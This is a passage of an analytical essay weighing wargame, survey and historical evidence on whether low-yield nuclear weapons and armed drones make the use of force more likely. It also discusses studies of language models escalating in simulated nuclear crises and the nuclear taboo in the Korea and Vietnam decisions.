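Players know which round is the last, so they can attack in it with little fear of reprisal. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded the final round, the coefficient for nuclear use rose to 0.214, about the size of its standard error. It rose because 25 games without the new weapons first went nuclear in the final round, compared with 16 with them. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, describe a similar pattern in preliminary results from SIGNAL. Once a conflict had started, it generally escalated faster in games with the new weapons, and games without them stayed non-nuclear longer. Low-yield weapons may therefore make nuclear use happen earlier without making it more common by the end of the game. In a real crisis, which has no fixed last round, a delay might give leaders time to resolve it.

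Reddie and Goldblum conclude that their evidence gives "limited support" to the idea that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Almost none of that support comes from their wargame. The article also analyses nuclear use by individual player, but the coefficient and standard error are the same as those from counting every game twice, so this analysis provides no additional evidence.

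### The matching survey

Survey respondents advised the leader of a country through three events: a rival's plan to build a military base nearby, a cyberattack from an unknown source, and a nuclear threat. They could recommend as many military, economic and diplomatic responses as they liked. The only nuclear weapons available to half of the respondents were high-yield, while the other half also had the new kinds. Their opponent always had the same weapons as they did.

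The share of people who recommended nuclear use rose from about 33 to 64 percent, while the share who recommended a high-yield weapon fell from 33 to 20 percent. Both changes were statistically significant. The coefficient for recommending nuclear use was 1.316, an odds ratio of about 3.7. The article's text gives the coefficient as 1.136, but only the 1.316 in its table is consistent with the table's other numbers.

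With the new weapons available, 46 people recommended a nuclear strike without recommending a high-yield one. High-yield recommendations fell by 13, so on the simplest reading, 13 of the 46 recommendations replaced high-yield ones and 33 were additional. By the rule from the earlier worked example, the new weapons would reduce total harm if each did less than 28 percent of the harm of a high-yield weapon. The low-yield weapon in SIGNAL does about 17 percent. If each person who recommended nuclear use had fired one weapon in the game, and nobody had fired back, the destruction would have fallen from 204 hexagons to 172, even though nearly twice as many people would have fired.

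### Why the game and the survey disagree

The longer list of options may explain part of the difference. Respondents with the new weapons had three nuclear options to tick instead of one. If a respondent has an independent 33 percent chance of ticking each nuclear option, the chance of ticking at least one rises from 33 percent with one option to 70 percent with three. The longer list alone could therefore have produced a rise as large as the one in the survey. It can't be the whole explanation, because adding options to the list gives respondents no reason to stop recommending the high-yield weapon.

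Respondents also ranked their recommendations, which helps show how seriously they favored each one. With low-yield weapons available, the number of people with a nuclear option in their top five rose from 31 to 54, in their top three from 29 to 49, and in first place from 9 to 16, an increase of about 70 to 80 percent each time. Reddie and Goldblum found smaller coefficients for higher ranks and infer that the new weapons matter less as people commit more firmly to nuclear use, but the similar percentage increases suggest otherwise. The rise in first place was not statistically significant, but so few people ranked a nuclear option first that the survey could easily have missed a real effect. A survey would need about 360 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Until someone runs one, the best estimate is that low-yield weapons make nuclear use a more common first choice,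 though still an unusual one.

The game has the opposite problem, because its players often used nuclear weapons even without low-yield options. They did so in 73 percent of the games that had only high-yield weapons, so a 31-point rise like the survey's was impossible. Many players whom a smaller weapon might have tempted were probably in games where nuclear weapons were used anyway. A large effect would still have been detectable, though. An odds ratio of 3.7 would have raised nuclear use from 73 to about 91 percent, and the data are hard to reconcile with anything above 81 percent. The game probably rules out an effect as strong as the survey's for players like these, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Testing whether low-yield weapons tempt cautious leaders would require a game in which most players don't use nuclear weapons when they have only high-yield ones.

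Both results may be right. Reddie's *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming* points out that wargames capture strategic interaction, which surveys don't. Survey respondents read about an opponent they couldn't deter and who never retaliated, so the survey measured only their willingness to use the weapons. In SIGNAL, players with low-yield weapons faced opponents who had them too. This may have made each side both readier to strike and more careful about provoking the other, and the two effects could have cancelled out. If so, the survey supports the critics' claim that people are more willing to use low-yield weapons, and the game supports the reply that deterrence offsets this willingness.

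The final round gives some evidence against the idea that fear of reprisal kept players from using small weapons. Reprisals were unlikely by then, so players who had held back out of fear should have rushed to use them. But among games that had stayed non-nuclear until the final round, 22 percent went nuclear in that round with the new weapons available, compared with 30 percent without them, though the number of games was small.

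Both sides had matching arsenals in the game and in the survey conditions compared here. The results therefore don't cover a country that gains a small weapon its opponent lacks, which makes them limited evidence about the W76-2. Reinhardt and colleagues list the matching arsenals as one possible reason the game showed no effect. Another is that having nuclear weapons at all, or having many of them, may influence players more than their type.

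### What the public will support

Other researchers have surveyed the public about nuclear strikes, usually to find out whether people feel a taboo against them. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear strikes and judged them mostly by their military usefulness. This suggests that people would accept a small warhead if it were militarily effective, but the experiment compared nuclear weapons with conventional ones, not large nuclear weapons with small ones.

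In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) come closer to the question by varying casualties and weapon type separately. In January 2023, they showed 1,046 Americans pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strikes differed in weapon type (nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber), chance of success (95 or 65 percent) and the number of people they would kill ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person judged 20 strikes.

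In this survey, casualties affected support more than any other factor. The closest equivalent to a low-yield strike was a nuclear strike that killed only "some" people, so the result supports the critics' view that reducing a weapon's harm makes it easier to accept. But when casualties and the chance of success were the same, people disliked nuclear weapons more than any other kind. When they had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a non-nuclear one that was less likely to, they chose the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time. A smaller warhead would avoid some of the public's objections, but people would still object to it because it is nuclear.

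The weapon's name might therefore matter. The Stanford Daily's *Scholar illuminates nuclear arms perceptions at CISAC talk* (2026) reports a lecture by the researcher Koch, who had asked people to choose between conventional and low-yield nuclear strikes. She said that countries such as the United States, India and Pakistan prefer to call these weapons "low-yield" rather than "nuclear" to shape how people see them. If much of the aversion is to the word "nuclear", a softer name could lower the threshold for use without any change to the warhead.

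Support for nuclear use also seems to depend on the other options available, though researchers disagree about how. Allison and colleagues think that people may tolerate nuclear use less when they can choose from a broad menu of alternatives. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, reports that comparing options can increase support for nuclear strikes. It also found that people who oppose nuclear weapons accept their use more readily as expected American troop deaths rise. Both claims could be true, because a cyberattack on the list gives people an easy way to avoid a nuclear strike, while a ground war that would kill thousands of Americans makes the strike look moderate. A low-yield weapon would then be most tempting to a government with no conventional options left that would kill few of its own troops.

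*Testing the Firebreak* (2026), named after the barrier between conventional and nuclear war, describes simultaneous survey experiments in India and Pakistan that asked people about being the target of a low-yield nuclear strike. Respondents found the threat of such a strike credible, as supporters of low-yield weapons would hope. But many in both countries were willing to respond to one with nuclear weapons, and many were willing to use nuclear weapons first. Support for retaliation wasn't universal in either country, though, and vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons moderated the desire to retaliate among people who strongly favoured their own compatriots.

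None of the participants in these wargames and surveys will ever order a nuclear strike. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that public support for nuclear use is so high and so easy to shift that restraint may depend on elites. He attributes the gap between elites and the public partly to how little most people know or think about nuclear weapons. SIGNAL provides a little evidence that elites may not be more restrained. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of high-yield use in a game by about 40 percent. But Reddie and Goldblum tested many player characteristics, so this result may be due to chance, and many people who work in national security will never advise a president.

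### Officials and language models as players

Governments have run nuclear wargames with officials and officers since the 1950s. Reddie and Goldblum quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who wrote that exercises with tactical nuclear weapons "undermined any claims that such warfare could be kept limited". The best-known example is Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon game in 1983 in which, according to the strategist Paul Bracken, limited nuclear strikes grew into all-out war. This is a reason not to be confident that a small strike would stay small. But one game with one set of players can't show how often limited strikes would escalate, and nobody played a version without the limited options for comparison.

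Researchers can run far more wargames with language models than with generals. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. They chose from 30 options, described in words, from surrender through tactical nuclear strikes to full strategic war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Strategic war happened three times, but a model chose it only once.

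The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into all-out war. Payne set the accident rate, so the case is not evidence of how likely such an accident is. It does show that a decision-maker can sincerely intend a limited strike and still end up in all-out war. Opponents de-escalated only 18 percent of the time after tactical strikes.

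Payne thinks the models treated the line between tactical and strategic nuclear war as the important one, whereas people since 1945 have drawn it at any nuclear use. If so, the tactical options would be very attractive as a middle choice. But every game offered the same 30 options, so the results can't show whether, without the tactical ones, the models would have fought conventionally or gone straight to strategic war.

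In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the nuclear strike suggested in their prompts. They asked eight language models to advise nuclear-armed states in 76 crisis scenarios. The models chose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. To some prompts, they added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was under discussion. In others, the strike under discussion was tactical.

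Mentioning a tactical strike rather than a strategic one led to slightly fewer nuclear choices for seven of the eight models and made practically no difference for the eighth. If small weapons were more tempting, it should have led to more. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 percentage points. The differences may be due to wording, because in a typical strategic prompt some decision-makers were "advocating" a strike, while in a typical tactical one it was "a possible option", which puts less pressure on the adviser. The list of answers also stayed the same, so no model could choose a smaller weapon. Nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, since every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers.

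Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it for advice, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's tournament. People also chose nuclear use more often in games than in surveys. They recommended it in a third of surveys and used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games when only high-yield weapons were available. Playing to win against an opponent seems to make nuclear use much more common than answering a question about it does, and in some cases this difference is larger than any effect of the weapon's yield.

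For GPT-5.2, the difference in the options offered may explain part of the gap. Payne's players could order a limited tactical strike, while Jensen and colleagues offered only one nuclear option, which in one of their scenarios meant launching a first strike. Payne has published his code, so someone could rerun the same crises without the tactical options. If the models then fought conventionally, most of the tactical strikes in the original games were nuclear use that would not otherwise have happened. If they chose strategic war more often, the tactical strikes had been substituting for it.

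## Surveys and wargames on armed drones

A country can send a drone without risking a crew, and critics such as Kaag and Kreps expect this to make leaders more willing to use force and voters more willing to allow it. Several researchers have tested this by presenting people with a hypothetical crisis and giving some the option of sending a drone and others only a crewed aircraft or troops.

The critics mostly focus on the decision to start an operation, but a state must also decide how to respond if something goes wrong. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, argues from cases like these that drones make it easier to start an operation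 but less likely that it will grow into a wider conflict.

### Starting an operation

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who had served in the US Air Force, put the first decision to 78 officers at two of its staff colleges. In the scenario, a hostile state had begun developing chemical weapons, and the United States planned to destroy the factory. Each officer read one of three plans, which used special forces, a crewed bomber or a drone. In every plan, the mission had a moderate chance of success and the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the American force. Two of the 25 officers who read about special forces would have launched the mission (8 percent), compared with 8 of 26 for the bomber (31 percent) and 17 of 27 for the drone (63 percent).

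The groups were small, so the true gap between the drone and the bomber, measured at 32 points, could be anywhere from about 7 to 58 points. If every officer who would send a bomber would also send a drone, about half of the drone missions would replace bomber missions and the other half would be additional. As in the earlier worked example, drones would then reduce total harm only if each drone mission did less than about half as much harm as a bomber mission.

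A third of the officers in the drone group cited the low risk to American forces in explaining their answer, which nobody in the other two groups did. But more than a third of the drone group refused to launch. Some officers doubted that a drone could destroy the factory, and one feared that a failed attack would provoke the chemical attack it was meant to prevent.

The public's answers are harder to interpret. When Lin-Greenberg gave 303 Americans the same choice, 61 percent would have launched the mission if it used ground forces, 52 percent if it used a bomber and 57 percent if it used a drone, differences small enough to be due to chance. He then asked a separate sample of 1,609 Americans whether they approved of the government's plan, and also varied the plan's chance of success. Drones were clearly more popular in this second survey.

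| Share who approved of the attack | Low chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drone | 40% | 77% |

A survey of 303 people could easily have failed to detect the drone's 16-point advantage over crewed aircraft, but probably not its 24-point advantage over ground forces, so the wording of the question seems to matter. Lin-Greenberg suggests that people who had to decide for themselves may have wanted to stop the chemical weapons by any means, or may not have known enough to judge the risks. He considers approval the more realistic measure, since citizens never launch attacks but often have opinions about them. That is reasonable, but it means the larger survey measures how much criticism a leader would face, which is only one of the things a leader weighs.

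Walsh and Schulzke found a smaller effect in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being secretary of defense and to choose between pairs of possible attacks. The attacks differed in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, risk to civilians and reaction abroad. People preferred drones to ground troops, but their preference for drones over crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. Using a drone instead of troops affected people's choices about as much as whether the attack was meant to fight terrorism or to restrain a hostile state, and less than a high risk to civilians did. Democrats were less willing than Republicans to attack at all, but both preferred drones to troops.

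Respondents had to pick one attack from each pair, so their choices show which kind of attack they would choose over another, not whether having a drone would lead them to attack when they would otherwise have done nothing.

In another of their experiments, each person read one version of a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen, to be carried out by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Drones again received the most support, by a fairly small margin. Readers expected far fewer American casualties if drones were used, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths. The preference for drones therefore seems to come from concern for the safety of American forces rather than a belief that drones are more accurate.

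Drones had a much larger advantage over crewed aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's experiments than in Walsh and Schulzke's, perhaps because the crew faced more danger. Lin-Greenberg told his officers that the enemy had an even chance of attacking the aircraft, whereas in Walsh and Schulzke's story about Yemen, the militants were believed to have no weapons that could reach it. Removing the crew changes little when they are already almost safe. If so, drones may have made the least difference, compared with ordinary air strikes, in the campaigns against poorly armed militants that worried the early critics. They would make more difference in a confrontation with a state that has good air defences.

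Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) studied that kind of confrontation for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2016 they asked three groups about a territorial dispute: 259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public, and 656 people with an interest in security, nearly half of whom had served in the military. Half of each group considered drones and the other half considered crewed aircraft. The aircraft had a 50 percent chance of being shot down.

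In CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, almost 52 percent of the American public approved of sending drones into the disputed territory, and probably only 10 percent approved of sending crewed aircraft. The report says the number "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft, which would make it about 42, but "by" seems to be a slip for "to". The report calls the difference statistically significant, which a 10-point gap would not be with about 130 people in each group, and it describes a 27-point gap on another question as "much smaller". The experts and the Indian public also preferred sending drones, by smaller but still significant margins.

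### Poor odds and civilian deaths

In one experiment, Walsh and Schulzke found no sign of moral hazard in American opinion. They told some respondents about peaceful alternatives to an attack and asked people to judge for themselves how likely the attack was to succeed.

In Lin-Greenberg's larger survey, approval fell by 37 points for both drones and ground forces when the chance of success changed from high to low, which suggests that people cared about success just as much when no Americans were at risk. Proportionally, though, approval fell by about half for drones and by 70 percent for ground forces. When the attack would probably fail, 40 percent of people still approved of using drones, compared with 16 percent for ground forces. So even if drones don't make people care less about success, a leader would meet much less opposition to an attack with a low chance of success if it used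 a drone.

Walsh had earlier found that the chance of success mattered less than casualties did. He surveyed 1,248 Americans online, and his baseline scenario was a drone strike that would probably succeed without killing any civilians or Americans. Support was lower when the strike was unlikely to succeed, lower still when the attack was a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties, and lowest when a drone strike would kill civilians. He concluded that the prospect of failure might do little to restrain a president. The later experiments give less reason for that worry, because in both, the chance of success affected support more than the choice between drones and troops did.

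Civilian deaths may restrain the use of drones more than critics expected. Walsh and Schulzke led some people to expect few civilian casualties from a strike and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to everyone. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and were less satisfied. The effect was weaker when a crewed aircraft carried out the strike. A reputation for precision can therefore increase the blame for each civilian death and make drones a little less usable. Support also fell when a strike put civilians in danger unnecessarily, even if the target directly threatened the United States. But civilian deaths can restrain drone use in this way only if the public learns about them.

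### After the enemy shoots down an aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied the second decision in *Wargame of Drones* by dividing 28 people with national security experience into seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, while the other three had lost an MC-12 and its crew of four. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

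None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, though one had agreed to destroy the missile site before changing its mind. The teams proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher state of alert or a show of air power. Players joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But all four teams thought doing nothing would invite more attacks.

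All three teams that lost a crew planned strikes, and two also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance of all three being in the crewed group would have been one in 35. But one of them planned to strike only forces that got in the way of the recovery. If only the two plans for retaliatory strikes count, the chance of both coming from the crewed group is one in seven, which is weak evidence. The team with the more limited strike plan still intended to send troops across a border, which is more than any of the drone teams definitely intended to do.

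Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey of 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

His earlier surveys help separate the effect of a death from the effect of having a crew. Among 1,609 members of the public, 20 percent wanted a show of force or an airstrike after the loss of a drone, 36 percent after the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued, and 47 percent if the pilot died. More than half of the increase from 20 to 47 percent was therefore present even when nobody was killed, perhaps because some people want to punish an enemy for being willing to kill. Among the 78 officers he surveyed, 37 percent wanted a military response to the loss of a drone and 81 percent to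 the death of a pilot.

The CNAS survey found a similar gap. When the other country had shot down a crewed aircraft, 64 percent of the American public approved of shooting down the next military plane it sent into the disputed territory, compared with 23 percent when it had shot down a drone.

### Shooting at someone else's drone

If people expect a mild response to the loss of a drone, they have less reason to hold back from shooting one down. Lin-Greenberg asked his 78 officers about a foreign attack aircraft approaching a coalition base without answering its radio. Fifty-one percent would have shot it down if it was a drone, compared with 10 percent if it was crewed. Among the 303 members of the public, the figures were 36 and 9 percent. In the CNAS survey, 72 percent of the American public approved of shooting down a drone over disputed territory, compared with 45 percent for a crewed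 aircraft.

Officers also interpreted the two aircraft differently. In explaining their answers, 59 percent of those facing a drone cited its hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 36 percent of those facing a crewed aircraft. In a wargame on the same theme, all three teams facing a crewed jet looked for innocent explanations, such as a lost pilot, a defector or a broken radio. Teams facing a drone were quicker to assume an attack and often skipped warning shots, partly because nobody was on board to see them.

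A crew can protect an aircraft by making an enemy reluctant to shoot at it. One wargame team sent a crewed plane along with its drone partly because the team thought Katunia would hesitate to fire on people. Replacing that plane with a drone keeps the crew out of danger but also removes that reason for restraint.

### Putting the decisions together

Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones will lead to more military confrontations, but that these confrontations are unlikely to escalate. His evidence supports both claims. But with enough additional confrontations, escalation could become more common overall even though each confrontation is less likely to escalate.

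The next table roughly estimates how often this might happen. It treats the share of people who supported each step as the chance that a government would take it, and assumes opponents think like the people in the survey. "Retaliation" means an airstrike on the missile site in the officers' survey and shooting down the next plane in the CNAS survey. For the officers' crewed aircraft, the table uses their answers about a pilot who died. The CNAS column for crewed aircraft assumes 10 percent approved of sending them.

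| In 1,000 crises | Officers, crewed | Officers, drone | CNAS public, crewed | CNAS public, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country sends the aircraft | 308 | 630 | 100 | 520 |
| Opponent shoots it down | 32 | 323 | 45 | 374 |
| Country retaliates | 18 | 68 | 29 | 86 |

In both surveys, a country is less than half as likely to retaliate for a lost drone as for a lost crewed aircraft. Yet retaliation is three to four times as common overall with drones, because countries send more of them and opponents shoot more of them down. If 42 percent of the CNAS sample approved of sending crewed aircraft, drones instead reduce the number of retaliations from 121 to 86. Whether drones increase or reduce escalation can therefore depend on how much more willing people are to send them, which the surveys measure poorly.

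The officers' answers also suggest that replacing bombers with the same number of drones might not prevent escalation. The country would retaliate almost twice as often, because opponents would be five times as likely to shoot. In the CNAS sample, where the type of aircraft had less effect on the decision to shoot, the same substitution would cut retaliation by about 40 percent. The exact numbers mean little, because the calculations combine answers about different scenarios and the officers' figures come from groups of 19 to 39 people. But the calculations show that restraint after losing a drone doesn't by itself establish that drones make crises safer.

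More retaliation also doesn't necessarily mean more deaths. In the officers' columns, drones lead to 50 more retaliatory strikes but prevent the loss of 32 crews. If each aircraft carried four people, as the MC-12 in the wargame did, drones would save about 126 crew members' lives. The additional retaliation would outweigh that benefit if each extra strike killed more than about two or three people. This comparison leaves out the people killed in 322 additional attacks on the original target and any lives those attacks saved by destroying chemical weapons. It also leaves out the small chance that retaliation leads to a war, which could outweigh everything else.

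### From answers to decisions

The officers in these studies would normally advise on such decisions rather than make them. The public has even less influence over a particular strike. Walsh and Schulzke think the choice of weapon would change the majority view only when opinion was closely divided. They point out that more than 70 percent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so the government didn't need drones to make the war acceptable. Public opinion may matter more for small operations, which a government might quietly drop if it expected casualties to cause trouble.

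Most of the participants were American, and Indians, the one large foreign sample, answered differently. In the CNAS survey, whether an aircraft had a crew made no significant difference to Indians' willingness to shoot it down or to retaliate for its loss. They were also much more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to clashes over disputed territory because of Kashmir. If countries with active border disputes show less restraint over lost drones, restraint is weakest where it would be most useful. However, the 102 experts from outside the United States answered much like the American experts.

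Each scenario also involved the loss of only one aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger responses if repeated losses start to weaken a country's forces, especially if the country has few drones. The aircraft in his wargame was an unarmed reconnaissance drone, so the country that lost it lost only equipment. An explosive drone may kill people, and the country it hits has little reason to care that the attacker's pilot was safe.

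The scenarios also limit the alternatives to the drone. In one of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, seven teams had to choose an aircraft for a reconnaissance flight along the border. Six sent only a drone and one sent both kinds, but no team could choose not to fly. The game therefore shows officers substituting drones for crewed aircraft, but can't show whether drones lead to more flights. His survey on the chemical weapons factory has the opposite limitation, because each officer could only accept or reject a single plan. One officer who rejected the bomber suggested a drone or a cruise missile instead. If many of the others who rejected it would also have fired a missile, some of the apparent additional use of drones was substitution for a weapon that the survey didn't offer. An experiment could settle this by giving every officer a full list of options, including doing nothing, and leaving the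 drone off half of the lists.

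## The historical record of small nuclear weapons, tear gas in war and drone strikes

Several American presidents had to make a real decision about whether to use a small nuclear weapon, unlike the people in those surveys and wargames. Harvey points out that the United States used none of its thousands of Cold War tactical warheads, and he stresses Vietnam, where he thinks there was little risk of a Russian or Chinese nuclear response.

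Many weapons were available. American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at 7,300 in 1971, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War* (2007) puts the number on land in the Pacific at about 3,200 in mid-1967, up from about 2,400 at the start of 1963. These totals include weapons of all sizes.

Harvey argues that deterrence kept the weapons from being used. But fear of nuclear retaliation can't have been the main restraint in his own example, a war where retaliation was unlikely. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) examined records of American decisions to find out what else held presidents back.

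### What presidents considered and why they refused

In 1950, the first year of the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave President Truman military reasons against using atomic bombs. The United States had few of them and might need them in Europe, Korea offered few good targets, and a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. A State Department official added that even if an atomic attack achieved the same result as a conventional one, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When the largest American conventional bomb barely marked a dam on the Yalu River, the air force chief reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy it, but Truman refused to use one.

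Reluctance to use the bomb may have influenced the military reasons given against it. Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find suitable targets in Korea, while those who opposed it tended to find none.

Tactical nuclear weapons were available by the time Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and the American stockpile grew from 250 warheads in 1949 to 1,187 that year. Eisenhower thought atomic weapons would be a cheaper way to end the Korean War. He agreed with Dulles, his secretary of state, that the "tabu" surrounding them "would have to be destroyed". In May his National Security Council approved a plan to use them if peace talks failed. American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts with mustard gas, then hit them with tactical atomic weapons. China accepted a truce within weeks.

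This is the closest the record comes to a before-and-after comparison, and it supports the critics, because the government became more willing to use nuclear weapons once it had small ones. But the president had also changed, and the war had reached a stalemate. Truman's government had also shown some willingness to use nuclear weapons. In April 1951 it authorised General Ridgway, the commander in Korea, to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside Korea. Nuclear weapons were not used in the war partly because China decided to settle.

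In spring 1954, Vietnamese communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Army planners concluded that atomic weapons could relieve it, but Ridgway, by then the army's chief of staff, had the study shelved, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*. At the end of April, White House planners asked whether a single "new weapon" dropped on Vietnamese reserves might be decisive, and whether the United States could lend one to France. Cutler's (1954) *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs* records that Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon doubted the weapon would work well in the jungle and expected napalm and ordinary bombs to do better, but were open to giving the French a few of the new weapons. Nixon's memoirs add that Eisenhower didn't think the United States could use the bomb "unilaterally",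 which, like the doubts about effectiveness, is not a moral objection.

Moral objections are much more prominent in the records on Vietnam. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defense and state under Kennedy and Johnson, both found nuclear weapons abhorrent. Officials also had political worries, including war with China, and one warned Johnson that people would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only against "non-whites".

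The military case was also weak. In 1967 four scientists from JASON, a group that advised the Pentagon, concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring "no decisive military advantage" even if the enemy had none, and that American forces would be very exposed if the enemy got some. The group estimated that about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each, fired at 70 American target areas, would essentially wipe out the US ability to fight in Vietnam, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

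In early 1968 the military began a secret study of nuclear options for defending the marine base at Khe Sanh, and Washington stopped it for fear of a leak. The next year President Nixon had his staff plan a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests against the war.

Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, came close to testing whether a milder weapon would be easier to accept. In 1965 he described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion above the battlefield would propel metal projectiles and have "only conventional effects on the target". In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners found the ideas technically interesting but rejected all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war,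 whatever its effects or location. Even removing every nuclear effect from the target made no difference to these officials, though one meeting is a very small sample.

### The taboo

Tannenwald explains this with what she calls the nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. Truman, McNamara and Rusk seem to have shared it. Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon mostly didn't, but they expected others to punish them for acting against it. In 1953 Dulles complained that the country was spending vast sums on "weapons we cannot use".

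The nuclear taboo rests on the belief that the weapon itself is wrong, even when it is small and used carefully. The taboo might have covered only large bombs. In the 1950s Dulles thought tactical nuclear weapons would inevitably become conventional, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs predicted that the world would come to accept nuclear use. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that protest movements, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons helped to prevent this, against the wishes of the American government.

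Tannenwald doesn't claim that the taboo explains everything, and the records don't let anyone separate its influence cleanly from the military and political reasons. McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had "nothing whatever to do" with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which Tannenwald finds implausible. Former officials also have an obvious motive to remember their restraint as a matter of principle.

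If she is even partly right, Harvey's argument is much weaker. Thousands of small warheads went unused while there was a strong taboo against using them, but critics of new ones fear that treating them as usable will erode that taboo. The record from the years when the taboo held can't show what would happen if it weakened.

Avoiding nuclear weapons also didn't necessarily reduce the harm done in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson on national security, later thought that low-yield nuclear strikes on ports, bridges and railways might have killed fewer people than the war did. The conventional bombs the United States dropped on Vietnam had the combined force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Tannenwald suggests that the stigma on nuclear weapons may shield other weapons from criticism by drawing attention away from them.

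### How little a run of zeros proves

Suppose there were 30 independent crises in which an American president could have used a small nuclear weapon, each with the same chance of use, *p*. The chance of no use in any of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. Since no president used one in these crises, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is roughly 10 percent per crisis.

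| True chance of use per crisis | Chance of no use in 30 crises | Chance of no use in 10 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 21% | 60% |
| 10% | 4% | 35% |
| 40% | Practically zero | 0.6% |

If the true rate of nuclear use were 5 percent per crisis, 30 crises would still pass without any use about a fifth of the time. Suppose small weapons had raised the rate from 1 to 5 percent. The expected number of nuclear attacks over 30 crises would rise from 0.3 to 1.5, yet a record of no use would be only about three and a half times as likely without the increase as with it. The record rules out a very large effect but is weak evidence against a modest one that would still be disastrous.

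Thirty is an invented number, and the real one depends on what counts as a crisis. Nixon said that he considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, while Kissinger, his security adviser, said that the government never did. Real crises also aren't independent. Eisenhower faced several of them with the same advisers and the same taboo, so his decisions are weaker evidence than the same number of decisions by different leaders. If 30 crises provide only as much evidence as 10 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 26 percent.

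Even a precise estimate of the rate would not show whether small nuclear weapons are more likely to be used than large ones, because the United States used no large ones in these crises either. The only two nuclear attacks in history took place before small weapons existed, but hardly anyone would take that as evidence that small weapons prevent nuclear attacks. None of the crises began with a nuclear attack on an ally, which is the situation supporters of the W76-2 have in mind, so they provide little evidence of how often a president would answer such an attack.

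### Tear gas in Vietnam

American forces did not use small nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War, but they did use enormous quantities of the tear gas CS, another supposedly mild weapon. Time's *The Great Gas Flap* reported that the United States had supplied South Vietnam with riot-control gases since 1962. When the American headquarters in Vietnam asked to use such agents itself, its superiors at Pacific Command expected a propaganda backlash. *The ‘Real’ Tailwind* quotes their suggestion that using CS on rioters first "might facilitate its introduction" into the war.

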